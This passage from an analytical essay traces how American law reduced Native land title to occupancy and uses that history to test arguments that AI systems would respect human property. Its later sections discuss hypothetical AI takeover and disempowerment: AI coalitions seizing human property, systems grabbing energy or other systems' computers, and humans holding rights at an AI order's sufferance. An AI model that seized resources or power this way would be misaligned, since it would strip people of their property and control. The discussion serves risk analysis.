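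Watson reports a more general version of this point from Tim Coulter of the Indian Law Resource Center, who argues that the government had no reason to buy the land if discovery had already made it the owner. Watson replies that the government was buying the right of occupancy, much as a landlord might pay a tenant to leave early. This is a good reply, because a purchase shows only that the seller had something worth buying. It fits Louisiana less well, because the government paid the tribes twenty times what it had paid France for the territory, although it spread the payments over many decades. A landlord would rarely pay a tenant so much more than the building had cost.

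Marshall's language of conquest is harder to reconcile with Native ownership. Blumm points out that the American treaty negotiators had disclaimed any title by conquest. He suggests that Marshall used military terms to explain why judges could not overturn the discovery doctrine. Congress controlled the Court's appellate jurisdiction and might have restricted it if the justices had upset the country's land titles. Blumm also reads Marshall's references to the "pompous claims" of Europeans as ironic.

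This accounts for Marshall's tone and his caution, but not for his statement that the government could end occupancy by conquest. A better answer is that owners could also be subject to conquest. In *Fletcher*, Justice Johnson called the nations absolute owners and still gave Georgia a right of conquest. Any country in the early nineteenth century could lose land in a war, and nobody inferred that its people did not own their land. Marshall's other statement, that discovery "gave exclusive title to those who made it," is stronger evidence against the ownership reading. Blumm says it is hardly clear what Marshall meant by title, but Marshall also wrote of an "absolute ultimate title," which is a strange term for an exclusive right to buy.

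### How owners became occupants

The historian Stuart Banner attributes the confusion to a change over time. In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), he argues that English colonists and their governments generally treated Native people as owners of their land, and that American lawyers began to describe them as mere occupants in the decades after the Revolution. The Supreme Court then made the newer view law in *Johnson*.

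Trade in preemption rights helps explain the change. *Dispossession* (Munshi, 2022) draws on the historian Michael Blaakman's finding that in the 1790s the government began selling its exclusive right to buy land that Native nations had not yet ceded. Speculators could then own and resell what had been a power of government, and having paid for it, they would naturally have preferred to call it land.

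Thomas Jefferson described the United States' right to Native land in two different ways within nine months. In June 1792 he told a British diplomat that it was an "exclusive right of purchasing from them whenever they should be willing to sell." In February 1793 he told George Washington that it was "in the nature of a remainder," a future ownership that begins when someone else's right ends. Other opinions were even further apart. In 1796 a congressman from North Carolina called the Native nations tenants at will. That same year Brockholst Livingston, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote in a private legal opinion that Congress had no right to require its permission for their land sales.

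Watson collects these statements, and they support Banner's claim that Marshall chose between competing views. The main evidence against Banner is the royal charters, which purported to grant land that nobody had bought. But colonists who held land under those charters commonly also bought it from its inhabitants, and in *Worcester* Marshall decided that the charters had conveyed only a right to buy.

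### Domination in legal form

Robert A. Williams Jr. rejects the discovery doctrine altogether. In *The American Indian in Western Legal Thought* (1990), which Blumm quotes, he writes that it reflects "a set of Eurocentric racist beliefs elevated to the status of a universal principle." He traces it to medieval popes who claimed authority over non-Christians. In 1493 Pope Alexander VI gave Spain the right to colonize and convert the peoples near Columbus's discoveries. But in 1532 the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured that even unbelievers had a natural right to their property.

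In *Johnson*, Marshall wrote that the "character and religion" of the inhabitants had given Europeans an "apology," or excuse, for claiming superiority over them. He added that European rulers "found no difficulty in convincing themselves" that civilization and Christianity were ample compensation. Marshall was probably being sarcastic, as Blumm suggests, but he still enforced the Europeans' claim.

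*Newcomb on the Indian Title of Occupancy* argues that people overlook the other title to the same land, that of a conquering and dominating sovereign. Doctrine of Discovery's web essay *The Marshall Trilogy* takes a similar approach and cites Marshall's discussion of the Proclamation of 1763 in support. Marshall wrote that the Crown had complete title to vacant lands and that, as far as its authority was concerned, "no distinction was taken between vacant lands and lands occupied by the Indians." The essay concludes that land counted as vacant if no Christian owned it.

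Marshall added that the Crown's title was subject to Native occupancy, which would make no sense for empty land, so he did not quite say the land was empty. The passage does support the narrower claim that Native possession did not prevent the Crown from claiming title, whereas prior possession by another European power normally did. The essay also replaces words like "title," "dominion" and "property" with "right of domination." This proves less, because the same substitution would work in any ordinary property deed.

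Marshall's ruling for Samuel Worcester is hard to reconcile with the view that these cases were only about domination. The best answer is that he denied Georgia power over the Cherokee but left the United States with most of its own. He still barred anyone but the United States from buying Native land, and he repeated that the world accepts rights won by conquest. Williams also objects that the doctrine leaves Native land claims to the courts and legislature of the country that took the land, with no appeal to an international body. *Worcester* did not change that, and Blumm concedes that the objection is hard to dispute in light of later decisions.

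*Worcester* also had little influence on how later justices described Native title. When Watson wrote, the Supreme Court had never quoted Marshall's statement about the limited effect of the charters, and it had quoted only once, in 1872, his statement that discovery could not affect the rights of people already in possession. But this answer is incomplete, because Marshall did not need to reinterpret the charters to free a missionary, and a judge who only wanted to justify conquest would have been unlikely to do so.

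The government had long bought land from Native nations, but Munshi argues that its exclusive right to buy was itself a means of taking land. The government promised to wait until the nations were ready to sell, but it expected them all to sell eventually and rewarded settlers who moved in early.

In 1842, Congress offered land in Florida to armed settlers while the Seminole were still resisting removal. An army general had hoped settlers would crowd the Seminole until they would "not only consent to remove" but "desire it." Under an 1850 act, the government issued more than 7,000 land patents in Oregon Territory, covering nearly three million acres. It finished negotiating with the Native nations there as settlers began to overwhelm them.

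These examples show how a government could use purchase to complete a conquest, but not that every purchase was a sham. The Cherokee refused to sell for years, and federal officials still wanted a treaty before removing them.

Munshi also asks whether ownership is the right word for what the nations lost. The political theorist Robert Nichols argues that dispossession turned people's relationship with their land into property and gave that property to someone else in the same process. The Mohawk legal scholar Patricia Monture-Angus describes the demand for sovereignty as "a request to be responsible" for the land. A lawyer who calls the nations owners may therefore be using the colonists' idea to describe the loss. But some nations used that idea themselves when bargaining with Americans, as in their 1793 reply to the federal commissioners.

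### A judge of the colonizing state

In *Marshalling Past and Present* (1993), Philip Frickey tries to explain how Marshall could write both *Johnson* and *Worcester*. He argues that Marshall separated colonialism from constitutional law. In *Johnson*, Frickey writes in a passage quoted by Munshi, colonialism raised questions "beyond judicial authority and competence." A court that owed its existence to the colonizing state could not declare that state's claim to the country void.

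Marshall could do more to protect Native rights when there was a treaty, because the Constitution makes treaties law and judges can interpret law. Frickey compares Marshall's generous reading of the Cherokee treaties with his reading of the Constitution. Marshall treated both as the foundation of a lasting political relationship. On this account, he could do little for the tribes in *Johnson*, where the land companies had no treaty to rely on, but a good deal in *Worcester*, where the Cherokee had several.

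Munshi is less forgiving, and finds it stunning that Marshall called the courts powerless to question a title by conquest after claiming for them, in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the power to say what the law is. The comparison is slightly unfair, since *Marbury* concerned a statute that conflicted with the Constitution, and no clause of the Constitution dealt with discovery. Still, Marshall announced that the government held the ultimate title, when a judge who thought the matter beyond his competence could have left it undecided.

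Frickey's account also depends on treaties that Congress can override. *Lone Wolf* showed how little protection they gave once Congress had decided to take the land. Judges can still limit the damage by insisting that Congress state its intention plainly. The Hualapai benefited from that rule in 1941, although they had no treaty.

### Four incidents of ownership

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights, or incidents. The table shows what Marshall decided about four of them in the three cases.

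| Incident | What Marshall settled | What he left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding other people | Occupancy could defeat an ejectment suit by the holder of a government grant (*Johnson*). Georgians could enter Cherokee land only with Cherokee consent or under federal law (*Worcester*). | How a nation could enforce this right itself, since the Court had dismissed its suit in *Cherokee Nation* |
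| Using resources | The nations could use their land "according to their own discretion" (*Johnson*). | Who owned timber or minerals that someone sold separately from the land |
| Selling | A private buyer without government authority got no title that American courts would uphold (*Johnson*). | Whether discovery had taken away the nations' power to sell or had only excluded other buyers, because *Johnson* and *Worcester* conflict |
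| Receiving payment for a taking | Nothing | Whether Congress had to pay if it took the land without consent |

The right to exclude others is evidence that occupancy was more than a bare permission. Someone with a license to use land, such as a camper on another person's farm, has no interest in the land itself. Watson thinks the closest match in ordinary property law is a tenancy at will, which usually lets the tenant exclude others.

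The comparison to a tenant at will fails for resources, over which Native nations' rights now look much more like an owner's than a tenant's. A tenant at will who dug mines or cut down the forest would normally owe the landlord damages, but in 1986 a federal appeals court held that aboriginal title includes full use of the minerals and timber. The Supreme Court had taken a narrower view in *United States v. Cook* (1874), where it compared Native occupants to life tenants, who could sell timber only if they cut it while improving the land. Watson notes that Congress and the Court later abandoned that restriction.

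The limit on sales is compatible with ownership, since owners sometimes hold land they may not freely sell. Blumm argues that national security justified the limit, because a Native nation might otherwise have sold frontier land to a hostile power. But that does not explain why the government also barred its own citizens from buying. Marshall also left the nations some power to sell under their own laws. The legal scholar Milner Ball, whom Blumm cites, concludes that Indian title was transferable, though worth little to a buyer whom American courts would not protect.

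The lack of a constitutional right to payment for a taking best supports the view that occupancy was only a permission, because it concerns a nation's position against the government itself. The nation's right to exclude others makes it look much like an owner, but mainly in relation to people other than the government. Watson argues that Indian title cannot be a fee simple of any kind, because the Constitution requires compensation for taking a fee simple and *Tee-Hit-Ton* requires none for taking unrecognized Indian title.

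His argument accurately describes current American law, but it does not show what Marshall created. In *Cherokee Nation* and *Worcester*, Marshall wrote that Native title ended by consent. If that rule had bound Congress, the nations would have been safer than settlers, whose farms the government can take for public use without their consent as long as it pays. Marshall never said whether the rule bound Congress. Blumm therefore blames the justices who decided *Tee-Hit-Ton* for the result, and blames Marshall only for the loose wording they exploited.

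Watson would also prefer the ownership view, but he thinks opponents of the discovery doctrine should admit that they have lost the argument in the Supreme Court. The United States could defend the doctrine fairly easily if it gave the government only a right to buy, but a rule that made the government the owner of other people's land because Europeans had found it is much harder to defend. He compares *Tee-Hit-Ton* to *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which remained the law until civil rights lawyers persuaded the Court to abandon it. Justice Neil Gorsuch later used the same comparison against plenary power.

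## Would AI systems protect human property because they need property law themselves?

Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen to human property in a hypothetical society where AI systems make and enforce the rules of property. Optimists argue that powerful AI systems would leave human owners alone because those systems would gain more from a general respect for property than from anything they could take. American history offers a partial test of this argument, since settlers took Native land even though they depended on secure property among themselves.

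### The fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer law to values* (2009). Most of the experts at a workshop he had attended thought it very important that future robots have the right values, but Hanson thought good law mattered more. He compared the question to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and need not care much what the local people believe, as long as they respect his property. Robots far more capable than people could likewise leave humans a comfortable "retirement income," provided they used the same law with humans as among themselves.

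Hanson did not explain why the robots would keep one law for both. A blog post replying to him, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, suggests two reasons. It treats law as a commitment by a large majority to side with anyone a stronger party tries to dominate. A group that wants to rob a minority must therefore recruit a majority, and everyone it approaches has a reason to report the plot. If the plot succeeds, its members are left in a smaller society with a precedent for looting minorities, and many of them could be in the next minority. Neither reason depends on compassion, so both might apply to AI systems.

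Another reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that an AI system that wanted people to live well would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. This is a reason to want good values as well as good law, but it does not show that law would fail without good values.

In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), Guive Assadi proposes that AI systems with lasting goals of their own should be able to earn wages, make contracts and own property. He argues that they would then have something to lose. If a coalition of AI systems took everything humans owned, each system would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken next, and all of them would have less reason to work and invest. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, so his employer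 has a commercial interest in AI development.

Assadi asks why the other forty-nine American states do not seize the property of Alaskans, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. His example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. According to figures he gave in an interview, industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest fell by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their population.

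War Communism is weak evidence for Assadi's argument. Russia was fighting a civil war, as he acknowledges, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone. The case supports the claim that a complex economy needs property rights, but it does not show what happens when a government takes from one group and protects the rest. *Tee-Hit-Ton* is a closer case than his hypothetical. The Supreme Court let the United States take timber from a Tlingit clan in Alaska without paying for it. Other Alaskan owners had little reason to feel threatened, because the Court had treated the clan's title as a separate category from theirs.

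The argument depends on how much each AI system would gain from seizing human property and how much the seizure would raise its own risk of expropriation. Suppose ten AI systems own 100 units of wealth each and humans own 50 in total. If the systems divide the human property equally, each gains 5. A system should refuse to join if it thinks the seizure would raise its own chance of losing everything by more than five percentage points, even ignoring any general fall in output. If humans own only 5 units, each system would gain half a unit, so an increase of half a percentage point would be enough to deter it. A small human share is therefore safer than a large one. But any rule that convinces the systems they will not be next makes the seizure more attractive, whatever the humans own.

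Assadi's optimism depends on three conditions. First, no single AI system, or tightly coordinated group of them, may suddenly outgrow the rest of the economy, because it would then no longer need anyone's trust. Second, there must be many kinds of AI system with different levels of ability. Third, AI systems must hold property in the same legal system as humans, which he thinks will happen if they enter the economy gradually and work alongside people for a long time.

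In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (February 2026), Daniel Filan asked Assadi how much risk would remain if society followed his advice. Estimating on the spot, Assadi put the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent, and at perhaps twice that if society did not follow it. His main worry was the sudden rise of a single AI system, which he said property rights could not prevent.

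Assadi also expects property rights to make AI systems better behaved. If AI systems earned their own wages, a company could recover its training costs only from systems willing to share those wages, so it would have a reason to train cooperative ones. Filan replied that a company able to do this could presumably also train its systems to treat humans well in other ways, so property rights would add little. Assadi answered that the values of later generations of AI systems might drift from those of the first, and that humans would then need the protection of property law.

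### Peace through trade

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose similar rights for a different reason. They argue that humans and AI systems would keep the peace because they could profit from trading with each other.

Their model begins with two sides that can each attack or leave the other alone. If both attack, each ends up with 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Enforceable contracts give them another option, a series of small trades in which each side gains 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

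Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is too optimistic. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less today than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. A discount that small is plausible for parties who trade every day, but not for those who trade once a year.

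The model also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans had nothing to offer, AI systems would do best to seize their resources. But they think human work could stay valuable even after AI systems surpass people at every task. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI system short of computer chips might hire people for the same reason. A system short of energy would instead have an incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark," because people need energy to live.

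Land in the American Southeast resembled energy in this example. The Cherokee and their neighbors had once sold large quantities of deerskins to colonists, but that trade had collapsed by the early nineteenth century. Cotton planters relied on enslaved Black workers and did not need Native labor. The planters wanted the land, which the Native nations also needed. A nation could sell land, but each sale left it with less to trade.

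Assadi expects humans will eventually live on the income from their property, as Hanson's retiree does. His argument does not require them to sell anything, so if he is right, human property could survive the end of trade between humans and AI systems.

### Owners who produce nothing

Filan doubted that the comparison with Alaska would hold for humans who produced nothing. Alaskans work and invest, they would put up some resistance, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. AI systems could choose to take property only from owners who did no useful work, so a system that was still useful would have no reason to worry about its own.

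Assadi replied that every AI system may become obsolete. A system that is useful today will save some of its wages, but a later model will eventually do its job better. The older system will then be an unproductive owner, just as humans are. It should therefore oppose any rule that lets others take from those who no longer work, much as a worker who hopes to retire should.

Filan found this plausible as long as AI progress continued. He then asked about a group of systems that did 60 percent of the work and would never become obsolete. Assadi suggested that the weaker systems doing the other 40 percent might see the seizure of human property as a warning and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the stronger systems could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could destroy the computers first. They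 agreed that nobody knows how hard it would be to protect the computers.

Assadi's reply works well against a rule that takes property from owners once they stop being useful, but less well against one that protects every AI owner, working or retired, and no human. American land law drew the second kind of distinction. Robert Fletcher could hold title to land he had never seen, while the Cherokee could lose farms they worked every day. The courts protected idle settlers as well as productive ones, so a settler did not have to fear losing his land when he grew old. The Cherokee also understood contracts, courts and written constitutions, which undercuts Assadi's suggestion that people fail to trade with ants mainly because ants cannot communicate.

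Assadi considers the possibility that AI systems would keep property rights for themselves alone. He points out that most natural ways to divide the world do not lead to wars of extermination, and he asks why AI systems would unite against humans when they could form mixed alliances. He also argues that denying rights to AI systems would encourage them to see humans as a common enemy. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats such a division as a more serious risk. If a minority is distinct enough, looting it may look like "a special case" that gives nobody else reason to expect to be next. The post therefore warns against giving humans and AI systems separate laws, "like foreign nations."

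### Jefferson's purchases and Jackson's removals

Assadi, who told Filan that he is not an expert on this history, contrasts two policies toward Native land. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native people to take up modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States would acquire the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale." Assadi thinks this was economically rational, though not necessarily just. He thinks Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokee was irrational even from a selfish point of view, because it taught the nations farther west that they could not trust the United States.

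Jefferson described part of his method in a February 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, governor of Indiana Territory. He hoped influential Native leaders would run up debts at government trading posts, because people who could not pay "become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands." The policy was cheap and effective. The anthropologist Anthony F. C. Wallace estimated that the United States acquired nearly 200,000 square miles from Native nations while Jefferson was president.

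Yet semi-coerced sales could also lead to expensive wars. In 1809, after Jefferson left office, Harrison used the same approach to buy about three million acres at Fort Wayne. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh rejected the sale, arguing that no single nation could sell land that belonged to all Native nations in common. He built an alliance against further cessions, and many of its members fought beside the British in the War of 1812.

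The two presidents' policies were also less distinct than Assadi suggests. In the same letter to Harrison, Jefferson wrote that if a tribe went to war, the United States should seize its whole country and drive the tribe across the Mississippi as an example to others. He encouraged some Cherokee to move west in 1808 and 1809. The Compact of 1802 with Georgia also dates from his presidency.

Jefferson assumed that people who farmed would sell the land they no longer hunted on. The Cherokee sold land until 1819 and then refused to sell more, partly because of their farms. Jefferson's policy let the government buy most of a nation's land cheaply, but gave it no way to get the rest once the nation had decided to stay. The government could then either accept the refusal or use force. Jackson's policy is therefore better described as what followed once the sales stopped than as a simple alternative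 to Jefferson's.

Assadi partly blames the removal on the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. This is not very convincing, because the government found enough soldiers to remove the Cherokee in 1838. A force of that size could probably have removed many of the settlers, if Jackson had wanted it to.

He also warns that humans may "end up like the Cherokees" if they deny AI systems all rights or go to war with them, meaning that humans would keep only part of their property. But the Cherokee had not denied anyone's property rights, and they had not fought the United States since the 1790s. Hundreds of them had fought under Jackson against the Red Stick Creeks in 1814. The Cherokee farmed, adopted a constitution and brought lawsuits, which is most of what Assadi recommends to humans, and they still lost their land.

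### What removal cost

There is good evidence that removal was expensive. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) estimates that the federal government spent about $75 million expelling Native people in the 1830s. The Treasury took in roughly the same amount from all public land sales over the decade, and some of that money came from land that Native nations had ceded long before. It is therefore not clear that the government recovered what it spent on removal.

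Much of the money went to the Second Seminole War, which lasted from December 1835 to August 1842. Many Seminole rejected the treaty that required them to leave Florida, and the Black people who lived among them feared that surrender would mean slavery. Common estimates of the war's cost are $30 million to $40 million, but these are rough and may include some spending on a war with the Creek in 1836. The whole federal government spent about $15 million in 1830. About 1,500 American soldiers died, most of them from disease. The army sent nearly 4,000 people west, and several hundred Seminole remained in Florida.

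One episode in this war supports Assadi's claim about trust. In March 1837, General Thomas Jesup agreed that the Black allies of the Seminole could go west with them. Under pressure from slaveholders, he then began returning some of these allies to slavery. In June about 700 Seminole left the camp where they had been waiting for ships, and the war went on for another five years. Later in 1837, Jesup had the Seminole leader Osceola seized under a white flag, which must have discouraged others from negotiating.

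The same thing happened in the West. In November 1864, Colorado volunteers attacked a camp at Sand Creek whose Cheyenne and Arapaho inhabitants believed they were under the army's protection. In 1868, a federal peace commission blamed the massacre for the war that followed, which it said had cost the government $30 million. This explanation doesn't require the Cheyenne to have been thinking of the Cherokee removal thirty years earlier.

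It is harder to show that Cherokee removal in particular made other nations unwilling to negotiate. Jackson signed almost seventy removal treaties as president, and Native nations went on making treaties with the United States until Congress ended the practice in 1871. Some of their leaders surely distrusted American promises, but they often signed anyway because they expected something worse if they refused. Distrust made it harder for the United States to take land in some places but did not stop it.

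The costs and benefits also fell on different people. Most federal revenue came from import taxes paid by people all over the country, while the land went mainly to planters, speculators and settlers in a few states. Many Americans evidently thought the policy was wrong or unwise, since the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97. But many of the people who demanded removal gained from it, even if the country as a whole lost.

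This weakens the comfort Assadi takes from calling removal irrational. Filan raised a similar concern, suggesting that if many AI systems each had a small chance of seizing some human property, one seizure might make others more likely. Assadi replied that the other systems might police the offender, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan answered that the United States would have had difficulty policing its own president.

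### Did settlers fear for their own land?

Sales records suggest that settlers became more willing to buy land after the Supreme Court reduced Native title in 1823 and Congress passed the Removal Act in 1830. If taking from one group made all owners feel less secure, settlers should have become more reluctant to buy.

| Year | Public land the federal government sold, in millions of acres (approximate) |
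|---|---|
| 1823 | 0.7 |
| 1828 | 1.0 |
| 1830 | 1.9 |
| 1833 | 3.9 |
| 1835 | 12.6 |
| 1836 | 20.1 |
| 1837 | 5.6 |

Land sales collapsed after a financial panic in 1819, and Congress stopped selling land on credit in 1820, so *Johnson v. M'Intosh* was probably not the reason sales were low in the 1820s. Sales rose slowly in the years after the decision and much faster after 1830, when many buyers chose land that the Choctaw, Creek and Chickasaw had just ceded.

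Other investors showed similar confidence. Planters brought enslaved people, their most expensive investment, onto the former Choctaw and Chickasaw lands. The number of people enslaved in Mississippi rose from about 66,000 in 1830 to about 195,000 in 1840, and by the end of the decade the state produced more cotton than any other. Investors in New York and Boston formed companies to buy land there. Mississippi sold $2 million in bonds to buyers in the Northeast and Europe to finance the Planters' Bank, which lent to cotton growers.

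Other causes explain the crash of 1837 better than Assadi's argument, which predicts such a collapse. In July 1836 Jackson ordered federal land offices to accept only gold and silver from most buyers, which made it harder to speculate with borrowed banknotes. The Bank of England raised interest rates the same year, and cotton prices fell sharply in early 1837. The economic historian Peter Temin traced the earlier boom largely to inflows of silver and British capital. None of these causes involved a fear that the government would take settlers' farms. Mississippi did frighten lenders in 1842, when it refused to repay $5 million of bonds it had issued for another bank, but they were reacting to that default rather than to the state's broken promises to the Choctaw.

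Sales could have risen even if some buyers had become more anxious, because removal put millions of acres of good cotton land on the market. Land prices do not settle the matter either, since most public land sold at or near the legal minimum, and no survey recorded what settlers believed. Still, if the argument were right, the taking should have caused a loss of confidence large enough to deter it, and the land market shows no sign of one.

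### The line between owners

The most likely explanation is that settlers saw a clear line between Native title and their own. In *Fletcher v. Peck*, Marshall had expressed the fear that if one owner's land could be taken, other owners could be next, but he used it only to protect people who held land under a government grant. Settlers had one law for disputes among themselves and another for Native nations, so Hanson's condition that everyone share a single law was not met.

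Assadi expects the weakest AI systems to defend humans because those systems would be the next most vulnerable group. White Georgians with little property were in a somewhat similar position, but Georgia's lottery gave them a direct interest in dispossessing the Cherokee by offering them Cherokee land, and many joined in taking it. A coalition of AI systems could likewise win the support of its weakest members by sharing human property with them.

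Seizing one group's property can also make people outside that group fear losses. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreign merchants were not targets, but they could not collect their debts from people in the Inquisition's prisons, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

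American officials usually dealt with this problem by paying the creditors. Treaties often set aside part of the purchase money to pay Native people's debts to traders. A trader could therefore profit from a cession even if it ruined his customers. This suggests that financial ties between humans and AI systems would protect human property only if a seizure would leave the AI creditors unpaid.

The United States also gave some Native people ordinary land titles, which partly tests Assadi's condition that everyone hold property in the same legal system. Under treaties of 1817 and 1819, some Cherokee families took individual tracts of 640 acres. North Carolina sold several of these tracts to white buyers anyway. In *Euchella v. Welch* (1824), the state's highest court ruled for the Cherokee owner, and the state then bought out many of the other Cherokee owners. Sharing a legal system gave these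 owners bargaining power, though most still gave up the land.

The Creek did worse under a treaty of 1832, which allotted most Creek families in Alabama 320 acres each to keep or sell. Speculators paid impostors to pose as the owners and sign away their land in front of federal agents. The government investigated some of the frauds, but fighting broke out in 1836, and the army removed most of the Creek before the investigations were finished. The Creek owners had valid titles, but these were of little use because local officials would not defend them.

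People who only narrowly qualified for full property protection could also lose it. The United States promised to respect the property of Mexican landowners in the territory it took when it signed the 1848 treaty ending its war with Mexico. Three years later, Congress required everyone who held a Spanish or Mexican grant in California to prove it before a commission. The commission and the courts eventually confirmed about 600 of some 800 claims, but a case took seventeen years on average, and many owners lost their land to legal costs and squatters. Congress had a legitimate reason for the inquiry, since many of the grants had vague boundaries, but settlers with federal patents faced no similar process.

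Most settlers could be confident that the law would never reclassify them as Native. AI systems might have less reason for such confidence, so Assadi's point about obsolescence is somewhat persuasive here. Developers already sort AI systems by generation, and a rule that first separated humans from AI systems could later separate old models from new ones. An older model that foresaw this might defend human property out of self-interest, as long as it still had enough power to make a difference.

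## What would it mean for humans to hold rights at an AI order's sufferance?

A person holds a right at sufferance if it lasts only as long as a more powerful party chooses to allow it. Since *Tee-Hit-Ton*, Native nations have held unrecognized title at the sufferance of Congress, though not of anyone else. Humans could be in a similar position in an AI order, where AI systems make and enforce the rules of property. They might keep their homes and savings only because those systems had not yet decided to take them.

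### Losing control before losing property

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without a war or a plot. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well today partly because they cannot run without people. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to labor. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could raise most of its revenue from AI profits and would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Some oil states already depend little on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

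Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, living on dividends or public payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford what they need to live. Humans could start to hold their rights at sufferance under relative disempowerment, while their lives were still comfortable.

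The paper compares this future with the cultural position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art it describes as flourishing with the help of modern tools while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The history of their land may be a closer parallel. Kulveit and colleagues write that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognize because "we have never seen its absence." The Cherokee had arguably lived without that protection by the 1830s. The United States still depended on people, but not on Cherokee labor or taxes, and it wanted Cherokee land.

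The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees about the danger and knows of no good proposed solution. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and imagine a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows an image from a book on military technology, in which inventors open a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

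This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider attempts to push back. They argue that many of these attempts would only move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on the market but more on the government. Still, Jedlička is right that organized resistance can change the outcome. Cherokee resistance delayed removal for years and nearly defeated the Treaty of New Echota in the Senate. But the Cherokee were resisting a government that already controlled the army and the land offices. Humans still control such institutions, so resistance would probably work better before they handed them to AI systems than afterwards.

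### Can an AI system own property?

No AI system owns property today. To own something, an AI system would normally have to be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold legal rights and duties. Human beings are legal persons because they are human, while corporations are legal persons because states have made them so. New Zealand has also made the Whanganui River a legal person.

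In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He worries that companies would use AI legal persons to avoid blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing.

Salib and Goldstein would let advanced AI systems own property. This partly answers the objection, because a system with its own money could pay damages. They also argue that the threat of a fine can deter an AI system only if it has something to lose. But a manufacturer could leave its car with very little money, so legislators would need to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

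Refusing to make AI systems legal persons might not prevent an AI order. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that writes a newsletter, sells subscriptions and carries out its own contracts. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the program could keep operating. Fagan would often give such a program to the first party to gain access to it and take custody, because untaxed programs could otherwise undercut competitors that pay tax.

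Like the discovery doctrine, Fagan's rule rewards whoever arrives first and does not require the consent of what the newcomer finds, though Fagan does not make this comparison. At present, humans make the rules about who may claim an AI system.

Chesterman thinks the question of whether humans should recognize AI systems as legal persons may eventually become whether AI systems "will recognize us." He takes some comfort from the past, writing that the circle of legal persons widens slowly but "rarely shrinks." The history of Native nations' land rights is less reassuring. In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court called the nations occupants and later wards. They remained legal persons, but the law gave them less and less control over their land.

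### Six features of Native title

The table lists six features of Native title in American law and what each might look like for humans. The last column shows how far writers on AI have raised the same point. None of these writers makes the comparison with the right of occupancy, so the human counterparts are speculative.

| Feature of Native title | Possible human counterpart | What would have to happen first | Have writers on AI raised it? |
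|---|---|---|---|
| The Court reclassified the nations as occupants | Courts put human titles in a separate, weaker category | AI systems decide property cases or write property law | Partly: Chesterman asks whether AI systems will recognize humans |
| A nation could use its land but had only one lawful buyer | People can live in their homes but sell them only to one AI institution | That institution gains an exclusive right to buy | No |
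| The government held the ultimate title | An AI institution owns the home, and the family has a right to stay | Land records start from a grant by the AI order instead of older human deeds | No |
| The government claimed to act as guardian | AI trustees manage people's assets and can exchange them without asking | The law treats people as unable to manage their own property | Partly: Kulveit and colleagues describe laws that people could not navigate without AI help |
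| In 1831 the Cherokee Nation had no court in which to defend its land | No court will hear a human's claim against the AI order | Human courts lose their jurisdiction or their power to enforce judgments | Partly: Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "increasingly alien" legal system |
| Congress paid for unrecognized title only when it chose to | The AI order pays for what it takes only when it chooses to | The order repeals the duty to pay, or rules that human title is not covered | Partly: Kulveit and colleagues discuss dependence on state payments |

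Reclassification matters most because it would strip human owners of the protections of fee simple title. It could also happen quietly, as it did in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, which moved nobody off their land on the day it was decided and in which no Native nation took part. A court in an AI order might likewise reduce human title while deciding a dispute between two AI companies, with no human present to object.

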